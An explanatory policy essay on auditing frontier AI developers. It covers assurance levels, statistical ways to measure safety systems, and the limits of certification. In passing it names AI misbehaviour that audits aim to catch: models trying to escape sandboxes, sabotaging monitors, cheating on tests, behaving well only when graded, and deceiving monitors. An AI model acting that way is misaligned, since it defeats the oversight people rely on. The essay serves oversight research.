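Proposals for auditing AI developers go well beyond checking documents. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's policy framework from June 2026, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe in more detail what an evaluator could find with different amounts of time and access.

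| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment |
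| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. The two highest levels were not yet feasible as of January 2026. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-1, and its staff will also see some internal documents of the kind auditors use at AAL-2.

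An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how a company manages its AI systems and may never test a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at models, computing hardware and management together, because an accurate audit of one part can still give a wrong picture of the whole company. For instance, a developer may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed.

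### Measuring whether a safety system works

Comparing incident counts would take far too long. If each developer had ten reportable incidents a year, researchers would need about 35 developer-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall (354 ÷ 10). With four developers in each group, that is about nine years, and by then the models and safety systems would be very different. If incidents came in groups of four with a single cause, as at Anthropic, the study would need about four times as many developer-years.

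If researchers counted near misses, and each developer had 200 a year, the same study would need fewer than two developer-years in each group. In mines, dangerous failures that injured no one predicted deaths, but minor injuries did not. Researchers would therefore have to choose events that could lead to serious harm, such as a model trying to get out of its sandbox, and leave out events such as a model giving a rude answer.

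The number of near misses a developer records also depends on how hard it looks for them. An outside team could apply the same search to a random sample of each developer's records, but the sample would probably miss rare, serious incidents. Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The team would therefore do better to count more common events and to sample most heavily from risky work such as hacking tests.

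Several developers have already accepted the same assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Repeating the assessment each year with the same methods would at least allow comparisons over time.

Another approach is to plant faults and see who finds them. Suppose an evaluator secretly plants 20 harmless faults, such as a disabled alarm or a fake transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor, and the developer's staff find 15. Their detection rate is 75%. If they found 30 real faults in the same period, the estimated total is

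real faults found ÷ share of planted faults found = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40.

About ten real faults would therefore have gone unnoticed. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because staff who miss 14% of faults have about a 5% chance of finding all 20. The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but evaluators may plant the kinds they already know how to look for.

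Researchers can test evaluation methods in the same way. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version, so the method detected a flaw the researchers already knew about. A developer could require every important safety test to pass such a check before relying on the test's results.

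Developers can also run experiments within their own companies. Suppose a developer has 400 test environments and wants to introduce an independent check of their network connections. It could randomly choose 200 to get the check first and compare them with the rest a few months later. If 20% of the unchecked environments had a faulty connection and the check halved that share, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the same engineers may work on both groups and apply what they learn everywhere, which would make the check look less effective than it is.

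A second team could repeat an outside audit without knowing what the first team found. If one team finds 12 problems, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

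The calculation works only if the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If a model behaves well when it is being graded, both teams could miss the same problems, agree, and report that almost nothing was left to find. One team should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model did in ordinary internal use.

### The case for and against certificates

Certificates give customers some influence over developers they cannot inspect themselves. A bank can refuse to buy from an uncertified developer, and buyers' threats to take their orders elsewhere improved conditions in Bangladeshi factories. CEPA argues that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives worried corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. But a bank worries mainly about wrong answers and leaked data, so its influence does little to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt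 other people. Governments have broader concerns, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the developers they buy from, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence.

Regulators can also build on standards. In July 2026, Europe's standards bodies published the first European standard to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to CEPA, once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the Act. It covers high-risk uses of AI, and neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001 can replace the other. Still, any regulator can more easily inspect a developer that already keeps logs, assigns responsibility and audits itself.

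The main objection to certification is that it can give false assurance. The Karachi factory received its certificate weeks before its deadly fire. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting gap in finance between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors promise. They also warn that an audit may cover a developer's safest product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. An ISO certificate can also become outdated well before its three years are up, because an engineer can switch off a filter in a minute.

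Preparing for audits can also divert effort from testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) partly blames the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster on a superficial approach to risk, and urges AI developers to engage with new risks instead of just following set procedures. A large developer can easily afford an auditor but may have few people who can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. If those people spend a month preparing audit documents, they have a month less for testing.

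The workplace evidence doesn't show whether the benefits of certification outweigh these drawbacks. Certification may well reduce everyday injuries, and it might also reduce everyday AI failures such as leaked customer data. The evidence doesn't show that it reduces severe incidents, because accidents in the chemical industry did not detectably fall when certification became compulsory.

A customer would therefore learn more by asking about the features with better evidence, for example which near miss the developer last investigated and what it changed as a result. Regulators should be wary of inspecting certified developers less often, as Denmark did with certified workplaces. They would be replacing some inspections, which have reduced injuries in experiments, with a certificate that nobody has tested experimentally.
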